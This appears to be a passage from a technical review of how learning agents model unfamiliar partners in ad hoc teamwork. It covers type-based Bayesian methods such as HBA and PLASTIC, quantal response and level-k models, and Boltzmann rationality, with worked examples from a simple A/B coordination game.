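HBA often identified the true type within three to five rounds, and usually within 20. The prior still had statistically significant effects on long-run payoffs against every kind of partner, because it influenced HBA's first few moves and the partner's reactions to them could change the course of play. Planning further ahead sometimes weakened this effect, because HBA could find a way to steer the game back, and sometimes strengthened it, because differences between the types appeared only at greater depth.

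The utility prior consistently raised HBA's own payoffs, and a similar prior built from the partner's payoffs raised the partner's payoffs and the total. A prior that put nearly all its weight on a random half of the types made no consistent difference, so concentrating the weight does not by itself explain the gains. These results are good reasons to choose a prior deliberately. But the true type was always on the list, so the experiments provide little evidence about which prior would suit a list that leaves it out.

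### PLASTIC: types learned from past teammates

In *Making Friends on the Fly*, Barrett, Rosenfeld and colleagues take their types mostly from experience. Their method, PLASTIC (Planning and Learning to Adapt Swiftly to Teammates to Improve Cooperation), has two versions. PLASTIC–Model fits a decision tree to each past teammate's recorded behaviour, which gives probabilities for that teammate's actions in any situation. It then weights these models by how well they predict the new teammates. To plan, it simulates many possible futures, drawing one model for each according to the weights. Simulating every possible future would be infeasible in their pursuit task, where predators chase prey around a grid and there are about $10^{13}$ states.

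Simulated robot soccer is too complex for this kind of planning, so PLASTIC–Policy learns a separate policy in advance for playing with each past team. During play, it only has to choose among those policies.

Barrett and colleagues expect the true model to be missing from the list, and they worry that Bayes' rule will discard a generally good model after one wrong prediction. They use a gentler update:

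$$w_{t+1}(\theta)\;\propto\;w_t(\theta)\,\bigl[1-\eta\,(1-\theta(a_t\mid h_t))\bigr],\qquad \eta\le\tfrac12.$$

A model that gave the observed action zero probability now keeps at least half its weight before rescaling. In the A/B game with $\eta=\tfrac12$, 12 A's and 8 B's leave the 0.9 type with a weight of about 90%, compared with 99.98% under Bayes' rule. But the weight still approaches 100% as play continues, and the learner still settles on the wrong action. The gentler update lets the other types keep some weight for longer, but it doesn't help when the best predictor on the list leads to a bad response.

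Barrett and colleagues say this update worked better in their informal tests, and they acknowledge that planning with imperfect models can produce errors of any size. They tested PLASTIC with more than 40 unfamiliar teams in pursuit and seven in robot soccer, all built by independent developers. It adapted quickly because the new teams resembled earlier ones.

Grouping past teammates into types carries a risk of its own. Xing, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Controlling Type Confounding in Ad Hoc Teamwork with Instance-wise Teammate Feedback Rectification*, imagine a pet-boarding business that tries two ways of looking after cats. Of 1,000 customers, 600 are happy with the first way, while only 500 of another 1,000 are happy with the second. Yet the second way is better for kittens and also better for adult cats. Numbers like these would produce the reversal:

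| | Kittens | Adult cats | All cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| **More company** | 560 of 800 (70%) | 40 of 200 (20%) | 600 of 1,000 |
| **More time alone** | 160 of 200 (80%) | 340 of 800 (42.5%) | 500 of 1,000 |

Company looks better overall only because the business tried it mostly on kittens, who are easier to please. More data of the same kind would not correct this. Xing and colleagues correct it by judging both policies on the same mix of individuals. With equal numbers of kittens and adults, company would satisfy 45% of customers and time alone about 61%. To make this correction, the designer must know which individual each observation came from.

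### Wrong types that still finish the task

A short list of types may work even if it omits the partner's true type. Albrecht and colleagues ask when this holds for tasks with an end point, such as meeting a partner at a door. They compare two versions of HBA. The ideal version always knows the partner's current and future types, while the ordinary version relies on its beliefs over a possibly mistaken list. At a minimum, the ordinary version should have some chance of finishing whenever the ideal version has one. Their strictest standard requires both versions to have the same probability of finishing within $t$ steps, for any $t$.

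They show that the ordinary version meets this standard if a probabilistic bisimulation exists between the two versions. A probabilistic bisimulation sorts the states of the game into groups that meet two conditions. No group contains both finished and unfinished states, and whenever the two versions are in states of the same group, they have the same probability of moving next to each of the groups. Because both versions start in the same state, they have the same probability of being in each group at every later step, including the groups of finished states. The two versions can still take different actions and pass through different states.

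The partner in the earlier example alternates between left and right, starting with left, and the learner has to match its move once. If the learner's only type repeats left, right, right, the learner plays left and finishes on the first move, as the ideal version would, so the condition holds. If the learner also has a type that always goes right, with equal prior weight, it has no reason to prefer either opening move. It then finishes on the first move only half the time, so it no longer meets the strictest standard.

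The condition is usable in practice because efficient programs can check bisimulation. However, the check needs the partner's true behaviour, so a designer can run it only for partners already imagined or recorded. It also applies to finishing a task, not to earning as much as possible, so it does not help in the A/B game, which has no end point.

### Testing a type during play

The weights only rank types against one another, so the learner needs a separate test to detect a false type. In the typical 20-round run of the A/B game, counting the B's would be enough. A partner who played B 10% of the time would produce 8 or more B's with a probability of about 0.0004.

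Counting actions works here because the hypothesis gives the same probabilities every round. *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2019, first published in 2015) presents a more general test for hypotheses whose predictions change with the history. Each round, the learner draws a simulated action from the hypothesis's probabilities for that round. It then scores how well the real and simulated sequences fit the hypothesis. One score divides the probability of each action by that of the most likely action in the same round, and averages the results. Under the 0.9 type, an A scores 1 and a B scores 1/9. The learner generates more simulated sequences, typically 50, to see how large a difference in scores arises by chance, and rejects the hypothesis if the real partner's difference is too unusual. It can test a single type or its whole weighted mixture of types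 this way.

Their nominal threshold is 1%, but they apply it to the height of a fitted curve relative to its peak. For a bell curve, this gives a false-alarm rate of about 0.24%. Because the learner repeats the test during play, even a correct type will occasionally fail, so it makes sense to act only on persistent rejections.

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy ran 1,000 simulated interactions of 10,000 steps each with partners that followed random sequences of probabilities. Half of the hypotheses were correct. With suitable scores, the test was right at close to 100% of steps, whether the partner had 2, 10 or 20 actions. Average accuracy was still 90% with only 10 simulated sequences. A score based only on overall action frequencies was very poor at catching wrong hypotheses, because all these random partners use their actions about equally often in the long run. The wrong hypotheses were unrelated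 to the partner's actual behaviour, so the experiment does not show how well the test detects hypotheses that are nearly correct.

When partners reacted to the learner, the test generally accepted correct hypotheses but did not reliably reject wrong ones. A decision tree may contain branches that the partner follows only after certain moves by the learner. If the hypothesis is wrong only about those branches and the learner never makes those moves, no test of the observed play can reveal the error. Accuracy was much better when the learner played at random, especially for decision trees. It remained fairly low for neural networks, some of which differed very slightly in their probabilities. The learner also gives up reward when it plays at random, which the accuracy figures don't include.

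A more basic limitation is that the test checks whether a type is true, while the learner needs to know whether acting on it works well. With about 8,000 rounds of data, a simple count could begin to distinguish a partner who plays A 89% of the time from one who plays it 90% of the time, but this difference rarely matters. In the A/B game, the test would reject both types, even though the best response to the 0.1 type is the right one.

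### Checking assumptions and predicting payoffs

*AlegAATr the Bandit* (Pedersen and Crandall, 2023) addresses this by using checks on its learner's assumptions to predict payoffs. The learner has a handful of ready-made behaviours, each built on certain assumptions. One behaviour for repeated games cooperates but punishes defection. It assumes that the partner is willing to cooperate and that punishment will bring a defector back to cooperation. Small programs called checkers score each assumption between 0 and 1 throughout play.

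Let $x$ be the list of these scores, $s$ the situation and $U(s)$ the payoff that the behaviour should earn if its assumptions hold. The learner predicts

$$\hat U(x,s)=c(x,s)\,U(s),$$

where $c$ is a correction learned from training games in which the assumptions sometimes held and sometimes failed. If mutual cooperation should pay 60 points a round but the behaviour earned only half its expected payoff in similar training situations, the prediction is 30. The simplest version of the learner chooses the behaviour with the highest prediction. Another also takes account of what each behaviour has recently earned. An assumption can therefore be false without counting against a behaviour, as long as its failure did not reduce payoffs in training.

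Pedersen and Crandall compared this learner with one that, much like HBA, keeps a probability distribution over its partner's possible behaviours and responds to it. They used five repeated games of 50 rounds, with 500 simulations for each pairing in each game. On payoffs scaled to a common range, the checkers gave an advantage of 0.21 when each learner played against a copy of itself. They made no measurable difference against unfamiliar partners that did not learn, which is disappointing because these partners were outside the set of behaviours that both learners had available. Games with 33 people also showed no clear difference.

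They also tried the checkers in a pursuit task with four predators and one prey. The learner surrounded the prey about as quickly as the best fixed strategies did, including on a larger grid than any it had trained on. This shows that the learner can choose sensibly among its behaviours, but a designer who picked one good strategy would have done about as well.

### When every type fails

A learner that rejects the whole list needs another way to choose its actions. Albrecht and colleagues suggest trying a new set of types or using a default such as a maximin strategy, which secures the highest payoff the learner can guarantee whatever the partner does. In the A/B game, maximin plays A two thirds of the time and earns an average of 2/3 of a point per round. That is more than the 0.6 the learner earns while it trusts the 0.9 type, but less than the 0.8 it could earn by always playing B. Maximin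 is needlessly cautious with a teammate who shares the learner's goal, because it guards against a partner who wants to do harm.

Another of their suggestions is to include a model that learns from the partner's behaviour. If the model is sure to find the true behaviour eventually, the learner cannot remain stuck forever repeating actions that never complete the task. In the A/B game, one could add a third type that predicts A with probability

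$$\frac{\text{number of A's so far}+1}{\text{number of rounds so far}+2}.$$

With equal prior weights and the same 20 rounds, Bayes' rule gives this type a weight of about 99%. It predicts A 59% of the time, and the learner correctly plays B. The learner does not need to run a test first, because the new type predicts those rounds better than the other types do.

This remedy works so well because the partner ignores past play. In rock-paper-scissors, the same kind of model would record only how often a copier played each move and miss the copier's pattern. A model that can represent many kinds of dependence on the past needs far more data, and the short list was meant to avoid the delay of collecting it. Barrett and colleagues consider it infeasible to learn a new teammate's behaviour from scratch in the time available. They combine a few observations of the new teammate with records of past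 teammates, giving each record the weight that most improves predictions of the new one. How much this helps depends on whether any past teammate behaved like the new one.

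## Second view: model the partner's errors in single choices

When no past teammate resembles the new one, a learner can still use the payoffs of the task to guess which mistakes the partner is likely to make. People often take the slower of two similar routes, but seldom one that takes an hour longer. If a partner's departures from ideal play follow a regular pattern, the designer can describe them with a formula instead of listing them one by one. One or two adjustable numbers in the formula can cover every degree of carelessness, and the learner only has to estimate those numbers. The hypothesis set then contains infinitely many policies, and it can include the true one without requiring much data or computation.

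### Mistakes that become rarer as they become costlier

Suppose the partner expects a payoff $u(a)$ from each action $a$, given what it thinks the learner will do. Under the logit response, it chooses $a$ with probability

$$\pi_\lambda(a)=\frac{e^{\lambda u(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\lambda u(b)}}.$$

The number $\lambda$ is the precision. At $\lambda=0$ the partner ignores payoffs and picks every action equally often. As $\lambda$ grows without limit, the partner almost always picks the best action. For values in between, the partner is less likely to make a mistake that loses more payoff.

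The same formula describes a partner who always picks the action that looks best but misjudges each payoff by a random amount. The errors must be independent draws from a bell-like distribution called the extreme value distribution, and their typical size is proportional to $1/\lambda$. In *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018) trace the idea to psychologists who asked people which of two lights was brighter or which of two sounds was louder. People's answers became more random as the difference shrank.

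In the A/B game, a partner that is sure the learner will play A expects 1 point from A and nothing from B, so it plays A with probability $1/(1+e^{-\lambda})$, where $\lambda$ is its precision. A precision of 2.197 gives 90%, the first type on the learner's list, and 0.405 gives 60%, the real partner's rate. A learner that treats the precision as unknown has both values in its hypothesis set, along with every value between them.

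After the typical run of 12 A's and 8 B's, the best-fitting precision is $\ln(12/8)\approx 0.405$. This is below $\ln 2\approx 0.693$, the precision at which the partner would play A two thirds of the time, so the learner correctly plays B. The estimate is rough, with a standard error of about 0.46, but the error falls to about 0.065 after 1,000 rounds, whereas with the two-type list more data only made the learner surer of the wrong type.

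A learner that only counts the partner's actions would do as well here, but the logit response is more useful when the task changes. Suppose all the payoffs double, so that matching on A pays 2 and matching on B pays 4. The learner that counts would still predict A 60% of the time and go on playing B. The logit response with the same precision predicts A 69% of the time, because the partner now has twice as much to lose by choosing B. Playing A would then earn an average of 1.38 points a round and playing B 1.23, so the learner should switch to A before it has seen the partner make any choices in the new game.

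This prediction depends on the precision staying the same. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2012), in *Evaluating, Understanding, and Improving Behavioral Game Theory Models For Predicting Human Behavior*, point out that adding a constant to every payoff leaves the logit response unchanged, while multiplying the payoffs changes it. Because the units used to measure a person's satisfaction are arbitrary, this dependence on scale makes sense only if people play differently when more is at stake.

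With more than two actions, the formula also makes predictions that a few observations could refute. If three actions have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, each one-point drop in reward must divide the probability by the same factor. A precision of 0.693 gives probabilities of 57%, 29% and 14%. No precision gives 60%, 10% and 30%, so a partner who plays that way is outside the hypothesis set, and the learner will settle on whichever precision comes closest. Still, the learner won't permanently rule out a type after one surprising action, because every action has some probability at any finite precision.

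### Quantal response equilibrium

The logit response takes the partner's expectation as given. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, supplied the expectation by assuming that it is correct. In a quantal response equilibrium, every player makes payoff-sensitive errors, and every player's beliefs match how often the others really choose each action, errors included. ("Quantal" is a statistician's word for a choice among separate options.) If two players are in the same position and each has two actions, the probability $p$ of the first action must satisfy

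$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda\Delta(p)}},$$

where $\Delta(p)$ is how much more the first action is expected to pay than the second when the other player chooses the first with probability $p$. The unknown appears on both sides, so the solution is a fixed point: a probability that reproduces itself when everyone responds to it.

A prisoner's dilemma that Goeree and colleagues discuss shows how to find a quantal response equilibrium. Two cooperators get 8 each and two defectors 3.5 each, while a lone defector gets 10 and a lone cooperator nothing. If the other player cooperates with probability $p$, defecting pays $3.5-1.5p$ more than cooperating, so it always pays more. With a precision of 0.4, the logit response to a player who never cooperates is to cooperate 19.8% of the time. The response to 19.8% is 21.7%, the response to 21.7% is 21.9%, and the sequence settles at the equilibrium of about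 22%. People in an experiment with these payoffs cooperated 20–25% of the time in the later rounds, whereas Nash equilibrium, which assumes nobody makes errors, predicts no cooperation.

McKelvey and Palfrey proved that such an equilibrium always exists, and that with logit errors it approaches a Nash equilibrium as the errors vanish. At zero precision everyone chooses at random.

The partner in the A/B game plays A 60% of the time, which does not fit any such equilibrium. It would play A more than half the time only if A looked better than B, which requires the learner to play A more than two thirds of the time. A learner who responds to payoffs would do that only if the partner also played A more than two thirds of the time. With a precision of 0.405 for both players, each would play A about 43% of the time in equilibrium. If the learner is responding to payoffs at all, the partner must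 be wrong about what the learner will do.

### Limited steps of reasoning

Level-k reasoning puts the error in the beliefs. A level-0 player does not think about the others and, in the simplest version, picks at random. A level-1 player chooses the best response to level 0, a level-2 player the best response to level 1, and so on:

$$a^{(k)}=\mathrm{BR}\bigl(a^{(k-1)}\bigr).$$

The standard illustration is a game in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100 and the winner is whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average. Level-0 guesses average 50. In a large group, where one player's guess hardly moves the average, level 1 guesses 33.3, level 2 guesses 22.2 and level 3 guesses 14.8. A player reaches zero, the Nash equilibrium, only by repeating this reasoning indefinitely. *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* (Camerer, Ho and Chong, 2004) reports that group averages in experiments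 are typically between 20 and 35, and move close to zero when the same group plays repeatedly.

A level-10 player, on this account, believes that everyone else is at level 9, although hardly anyone is. Camerer and colleagues' own model, the cognitive hierarchy, lets players recognise that others differ. The share of players who take $k$ steps follows a Poisson distribution,

$$f(k)=\frac{e^{-\tau}\tau^k}{k!},$$

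where $\tau$ is the average number of steps. Each further step becomes rarer relative to the one before it, which Camerer and colleagues justify by the limits of working memory. A player who takes $k$ steps knows the relative shares of players who take fewer, but ignores the possibility that anyone takes as many or more.

They suggest that $\tau=1.5$ suits many games. A two-step player then believes that 40% of the others take no steps and 60% take one. It expects an average of $0.4\times 50+0.6\times 33.3=40$ and guesses 26.7, whereas a level-2 player would guess 22.2. Players who take more steps have more accurate beliefs in this model, but beyond a certain point another step changes almost nothing.

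Camerer and colleagues also apply the model to teams that must decide whether to attempt a joint plan. Each member gets 1 if everyone joins, but those who join get nothing if anyone stays out. Suppose staying out always pays 0.4. A one-step player assumes that each teammate joins at random, with a probability of one half. With one teammate, the player expects the plan to succeed half the time and joins. With two, the chance of success is a quarter, so the player stays out. Players who take more steps make the same choice as the one-step player. The model therefore predicts that most pairs will attempt the plan and most groups of three will not. In experiments, larger groups do fail more often.

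A partner's choice may not reveal how many steps of reasoning it took. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, give the example of two players who each claim part of a pool of items and get nothing if their claims overlap. With ten coins, if level 0 claims four, level 1 claims the remaining six and level 2 claims four, so a claim of four could come from either level 0 or level 2. To test language models, they designed games in which each level leads to a different action. In one, a player earns a bonus for choosing a number exactly 3 below one neighbour's, and a smaller bonus for choosing one exactly 7 above the other neighbour's. Successive levels choose 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16 and 13 before the sequence repeats. Few real tasks separate the levels this clearly. In the A/B game, level 1 plays B because a random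 partner makes B worth 1 point and A worth half a point, and every higher level also plays B.

### Slips and wrong beliefs call for different responses

According to Camerer and colleagues, quantal response equilibrium assumes that players have correct beliefs but don't always choose the best response, while the cognitive hierarchy model assumes that players above step zero respond perfectly to beliefs that may be wrong. A learner may need to identify which explanation applies to its partner, even when both predict the same behaviour.

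Two different partners in the A/B game can both play A 60% of the time. The careless one is certain that the learner will play A and has a precision of 0.405. The misinformed one has a precision of 4.05, ten times as high, but thinks the learner will play A only 70% of the time. It therefore expects 0.7 points from A and 0.6 from B, a difference of only a tenth of a point. The learner cannot tell the two apart from any number of rounds of this game as long as the partners' beliefs stay the same.

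If the learner announces that it will play B and the partner believes it, the careless partner switches to B only 69% of the time, and the learner's earnings rise from 0.8 to 1.38 points. The misinformed partner plays B almost every time, and the learner earns 2. If the announcement reduces the learner's earnings by 0.9 points, the learner should make it to the misinformed partner but not to the careless one.

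The learner could find out which partner it has by watching it play a slightly different game. If the reward for matching on B fell from 2 to 1, the careless partner would still play A 60% of the time, because it never expected that reward, while the misinformed partner would play A about 84% of the time. Doubling every payoff would not help, since both partners would then play A 69% of the time.

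### Combining the two

A partner can have wrong beliefs and also make slips. The quantal level-k model includes both, and Wright and Leyton-Brown found that it predicted people's first choices in unfamiliar games better than models with only one of them. In this model, players at levels 1 and 2 use the logit response instead of the best response. It has five parameters: the shares of players at levels 1 and 2, a precision for each, and the precision that level-2 players attribute to level 1, which may be wrong. A plain level-k model also needs some allowance for error, since it would otherwise give zero probability to most actions. The version that Wright and Leyton-Brown tested adds a fixed chance of a slip, regardless of how much payoff the player would lose.

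The quantal cognitive hierarchy combines the logit response with the Poisson model's beliefs. Let $\pi_{0:k-1}$ be the average behaviour of players who take fewer than $k$ steps, weighted by their shares. Then

$$\pi_k(a)\;\propto\;\exp\bigl\{\lambda\,u(a,\pi_{0:k-1})\bigr\},$$

where $u(a,\pi_{0:k-1})$ is the expected payoff of $a$ against that average. Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer, in *Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies*, link the two traditions from the other side. They let players differ in precision and underestimate the precision of others, and show that the cognitive hierarchy is a special case.

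With a precision of 1 and an average of 1.5 steps of reasoning, players in the A/B game who take one, two and three steps play A 38%, 33% and 31% of the time. Level 0 plays A half the time, so B looks better to players at every higher level, and none of them plays A more than half the time at any precision. The real partner, who plays A 60% of the time, is therefore still not among the modelled policies.

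The assumption that level 0 picks at random excludes the true policy from the model. *Models of Level-0 Behavior for Predicting Human Behavior in Games* (2016) replaces this assumption with richer descriptions of what people do before they think about others. If level 0 plays A out of habit, a level-1 partner with a precision of 0.405 plays A 60% of the time, and realizability holds again. But the designer has to know about the habit or include enough possible habits to cover it, which brings back some of the guesswork that the formula was supposed to remove.

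### Nested reasoning in a team

The choice of level 0 can do more damage in a team than in a guessing game. Chandrasekaran, Doshi and colleagues (2014), in *Team Behavior in Interactive Dynamic Influence Diagrams*, study agents that plan by modelling a partner, who models them in turn, down to a level 0 that models nobody. Their example has two agents on a grid, each about to move one cell:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
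|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 15 | 1 (first agent) | 10 |
| **Centre** | 1 | 1 | 1 (second agent) |
| **Bottom** | 1 | 1 | 15 |

Each agent collects the number in the cell it enters. If both agents enter the same cell, the team gets twice the sum of their two rewards. The best plan is to meet in the top right corner, which earns $2\times(10+10)=40$.

A level-0 agent looks only at its own reward, so the first agent would go left and the second down, for 15 each. At level 1, the first agent predicts that the second will go down, and its best response is still to go left. The second agent reasons in the same way. Agents at level 2 and above therefore make the same predictions and choices, and the team earns 30 at every level.

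If the second agent will go either up or down, the first should go right, towards the corner, whenever the chance of up exceeds one quarter. This earns more on average, even though it yields only 25 when the second agent goes down. The nested reasoner never considers going right because its model assigns zero probability to the second agent going up. The same problem occurs in the A/B game. If level 0 always plays A, all higher levels play A too, and the pair earns 1 point a round when it could earn 2.

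As a remedy, Chandrasekaran and colleagues propose adding level-0 models that learn by trial and error. A simulated second agent tries out moves while the first follows a fixed policy. If that policy moves right, the second agent will eventually try going up, receive the reward of 40 and learn to repeat that move. The planning agent then adds the learned policy to its models of the partner. Trying every fixed policy would take too long, so the method starts from random ones and searches for pairs of policies that do well together. It then keeps only the learned policies with the highest expected rewards.

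In a three-step version of the grid task, the expected reward rose from 25.7 with ordinary level-0 models to 41.9 with learning ones, compared with 43.9 for a team planned jointly from the start. In a task where two agents can push a large box only together, it rose from 4.8 to 76.5, compared with 85.2 for joint planning. These figures come from a version of the method that gives more weight to policies with higher expected rewards, and so relies on the partner having also found the cooperative plan. In tests with teammates who acted at random or repeated a fixed pattern, the method still usually did better than an earlier planner that assumed an optimal teammate, though each result averages only ten runs.

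### Whether quantal response can explain anything at all

Adding parameters makes it more likely that the true partner is in the family, but a family that contains every possible partner predicts nothing. Haile, Hortacsu and Kosenok (2008), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, showed that quantal response equilibrium has this defect if there are too few limits on the errors. For any finite game and any behaviour that gives every action a positive probability, there are error distributions, with an average error of zero for every action, that make this behaviour a quantal response equilibrium. This remains true if the errors must be independent across actions, or if they must have the same distribution for every action, provided they need not meet both conditions.

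*Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2005) gives an example of how easily errors can be chosen to produce a desired prediction. One option pays 1 and another pays 2, and we want a model in which people choose the worse one 90% of the time. We set the error on the better option to zero, and the error on the worse option to $+2$ with probability 0.9 and $-18$ with probability 0.1. The error on the worse option averages zero, as required, but 90% of the time it makes that option appear to pay 3, so people choose it.

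A good fit in a single game is therefore no evidence for the theory unless the researcher restricted the errors beforehand, even if people play the game many times. Haile and colleagues add that when the payoffs are unknown, behaviour in one game reveals nothing about them if any payoffs are compatible with any behaviour. A learner trying to infer its partner's goal would then learn nothing about that goal from watching the partner play that one game.

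The usual reply is that nobody uses the theory in this unrestricted form. Goeree and colleagues note that almost all applications assume errors that are independent and identically distributed, as the logit response does. Under this assumption, an action that pays more is always more likely than one that pays less, and two actions that pay the same are equally likely. So in the prisoner's dilemma, people must cooperate less than half the time, whatever the precision. In the A/B game, no equilibrium has the partner playing A between half and two thirds of the time, which is why the 60% partner could refute the theory in this form. In their 2005 paper, Goeree and colleagues drop the error distributions and instead require directly that every action has positive probability, that probabilities vary smoothly with payoffs, that raising an action's payoff makes it more likely, and that better actions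 are more likely than worse ones.

Assuming i.i.d. errors has odd consequences, because similar actions ought to have similar errors. Suppose a partner can leave a room by the left or the right door and both are equally good. The logit response gives each door a probability of one half. If the designer instead describes the right door as two actions, walking through on the near side and walking through on the far side, each of the three actions gets one third, so the right door gets two thirds even though the room is the same. A designer who uses the logit response therefore has to be careful about what counts as one action.

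The tests that Haile and colleagues consider most promising compare behaviour in different games while holding the error distribution fixed. Under a fixed distribution, if a change in the game raises the expected payoff of one action without changing the others, that action must become more common. They observe that researchers typically forgo this test by estimating a new precision for each variant of a game, and that one formal test rejected a fixed distribution. A fixed distribution is the condition that matters most for a learner, because the precision it estimates in one task is useful in the next only if it carries over. The argument for switching to A in the A/B game with doubled payoffs depended entirely on this condition.

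Some later versions of the theory do not assume a specific formula. *Rank-dependent choice equilibrium*, by Goeree, Holt and colleagues, and *Quantal Response Equilibrium with Symmetry* both predict a set of possible choice probabilities instead of a single one. A learner can act on such a prediction whenever the same action is best throughout the set. In the A/B game, the learner knows to play B if the whole set lies below two thirds.

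## The second view in longer tasks: errors that persist

The logit response treats each mistake as independent of the others, but in longer tasks people tend to repeat their mistakes. Someone who takes a slow route to work on Monday will probably take it again on Tuesday. A learner can use this regularity only if its model of the partner allows for repeated mistakes, and the standard extension of the logit response to longer tasks doesn't allow for them.

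### Boltzmann rationality

A trajectory $\xi$ is the full sequence of states and actions in an episode. Boltzmann rationality applies the logit response to whole trajectories:

$$P(\xi)\;\propto\;\exp\Bigl\{\lambda\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Bigr\}.$$

Here $R(s_t,a_t)$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\lambda$ is the precision. If chance also affects what happens, the formula needs an extra factor for the chance events.

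Laidlaw and Dragan (2022) point out in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* that under this model, past actions do not help to predict future ones. Suppose the partner has reached some state and can continue in several ways. The continuations share the same past, so the rewards already collected multiply the probability of each by the same factor. This factor cancels when the learner compares them, so the prediction depends only on the current state. Earlier actions can help only while the learner is unsure of the partner's goal or precision.

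### A partner who repeats a cycle

Suppose the partner in the A/B game keeps repeating the cycle A, A, A, B, B. It plays A 60% of the time, like the random partner in the earlier examples. Every round of the game is the same, so Boltzmann rationality gives A the same probability in every round. The learner's best reply is always to play B, which earns 0.8 points a round. If it tracked the cycle, it would match every move and earn

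$$\frac{3\times 1+2\times 2}{5}=1.4.$$

The learner therefore loses 0.6 points a round, even though it correctly estimates that the partner plays A 60% of the time. A test that only counted the partner's actions would not detect the problem.

How much the learner can earn depends on how many of the partner's moves it remembers:

| Moves remembered | Best average payoff |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.8 |
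| 2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.4 |

Remembering one move does not help the learner, whose overall average is still 0.8. After an A, the partner plays A again two thirds of the time, so both of the learner's actions earn 2/3 of a point on average. After a B, the partner is equally likely to play A or B, so playing B earns 1 point on average. The learner must remember three moves to predict every move.

### The Boltzmann policy distribution

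Laidlaw and Dragan's remedy is to apply the formula to policies. They assume that a person settles on policy $\pi$ with probability

$$P(\pi)\;\propto\;\exp\{\lambda J(\pi)\},$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the total discounted reward that the policy can expect. The person then keeps to that policy. Each action is now evidence about the policy, and so about what the person will do later, and the learner can update its beliefs by Bayes' rule.

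In one illustration, a person can walk to work by route A, B or C. Route B is the shortest, but the person takes route A four days in a row. Boltzmann rationality still assigns a high probability to route B on the fifth day, whereas the Boltzmann policy distribution predicts route A.

How fast the prediction changes depends on how consistent people are assumed to be. The policy distribution starts from weights that do not depend on rewards, and Laidlaw and Dragan chose weights that favour policies which nearly always take the same action in a given state. Suppose there are two routes, and rewards favour the better one by a factor of $e^2$ (about 7.4) in both models. Boltzmann rationality then gives the worse route a 12% chance every day. With Laidlaw and Dragan's starting weights, the policy distribution gives it 20% on the first day, 71% after the person has taken it once and 93% after four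 times. With starting weights that did not favour consistent policies, the figure after four times would be 79%.

Computing the distribution exactly is infeasible in a task with thousands of states, so Laidlaw and Dragan approximate it with a neural network. The network takes the current state and a list of random numbers, called a latent vector, and returns a probability for each action. Each latent vector gives a different policy. They train the network to produce policies that earn high rewards but remain varied. In a small task where an agent carries apples around an obstacle, one number in the latent vector came to control the agent's route to the tree, and another its route back.

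To make predictions in larger tasks, they sampled 50,000 policies from the network and played out an episode with each. They then trained a second network on these episodes to predict the next action from all the earlier ones. The second network needs no human data and adapts to a person within a single episode.

The policies in this model depend only on the current state, so in the A/B game the cycling partner would still look like someone who plays A 60% of the time. A designer could fix this by including the partner's last three moves in the state, but would first have to suspect that those moves matter.

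### Tests in Overcooked

Laidlaw and Dragan tested the model in Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup together in a shared kitchen. They used existing recordings of pairs of people playing in three kitchen layouts. Each episode lasted about 1,200 steps, or three minutes. At each step, a model had to predict a player's next action from that player's record so far.

In all three layouts, Boltzmann rationality predicted no better than random guessing. Even though the Boltzmann policy distribution had seen no human play before the episode began, it did nearly as well as a model trained to imitate other people's recorded play in the same layout. However, the players did nothing in most steps, so a model can score well by predicting inaction. When Laidlaw and Dragan left those steps out, Boltzmann rationality improved, but the other two models still predicted better.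 The policy distribution then picked the right action slightly less often than the imitation model.

Laidlaw and Dragan also trained agents to cooperate with simulated people drawn from each model. They tested these agents not with real people but with a program trained to imitate recordings of human play that they had set aside. The agents trained with the policy distribution did consistently better than those trained with Boltzmann rationality. Giving an agent a memory of its partner's earlier actions made little difference, although an agent needs such a memory to adapt to a partner's habits. Laidlaw and Dragan suggest that agents with memory may simply be harder to train. It is also possible that most of the benefit came from training with varied partners rather than from adapting during play.

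The model still assumes that the learner knows the reward and that the partner is probably close to optimal. A very poor player's policy has almost no prior weight, so the learner needs a lot of evidence before it gives that policy much weight. *Robust Robot Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2023) shows how planning for too narrow a range of human behaviour can fail badly. Participants worked with a simulated robot in a computer game, and one version of the robot allowed for only a few high-quality human actions. When a participant made a mistake and had to go back to the toolbox, that robot got stuck repeating itself. Versions planned around a wider range of human behaviour mostly coped, and none of the participants preferred the narrow version.

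The partner must also keep to one policy throughout the episode, which rules out someone who is still learning the game. Recent work often makes the same assumption. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) gives a robot a finite bank of policies for each goal a person might have, and assumes that the person does not change goal or policy during the interaction.

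### Precision that varies with the situation

*AssistanceZero* (2025) lists Laidlaw and Dragan's work among the methods of modelling people that it builds on. It trains assistants for a setting with about $10^{400}$ possible goals, where a learner cannot assume that it knows the reward.

Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, keeps the formula for trajectories but lets the precision vary from state to state, so that a person can be careful in familiar situations and erratic in difficult ones. If the learner must also infer the reward, it cannot tell from one person's data whether that person is careless in a state or merely cares little about it. Each state contributes $\lambda(s)R(s)$ to the exponent, so doubling the precision and halving the reward leaves the exponent unchanged. Lerner therefore uses records from several people and assumes that they all share the same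 goal. He did not carry out the planned experiments with human data, so it is unclear how well this works.

Varying the precision also does not let the learner predict which mistake a person will repeat. If turning left and turning right are equally bad mistakes, the model gives them equal probability even after the person has turned left ten times.

*Quantifying Human Rationality in Ad-hoc Teamwork* (Hanina, Mirsky and colleagues, 2022) was a preliminary attempt to measure such differences. It used records of 45 people who each played 16 versions of a grid game in which a worker walks to one of several stations and a robot has to fetch the right tool. For each state, Hanina and colleagues calculated how often people took a step on a shortest path to the goal, then converted this share into a precision.

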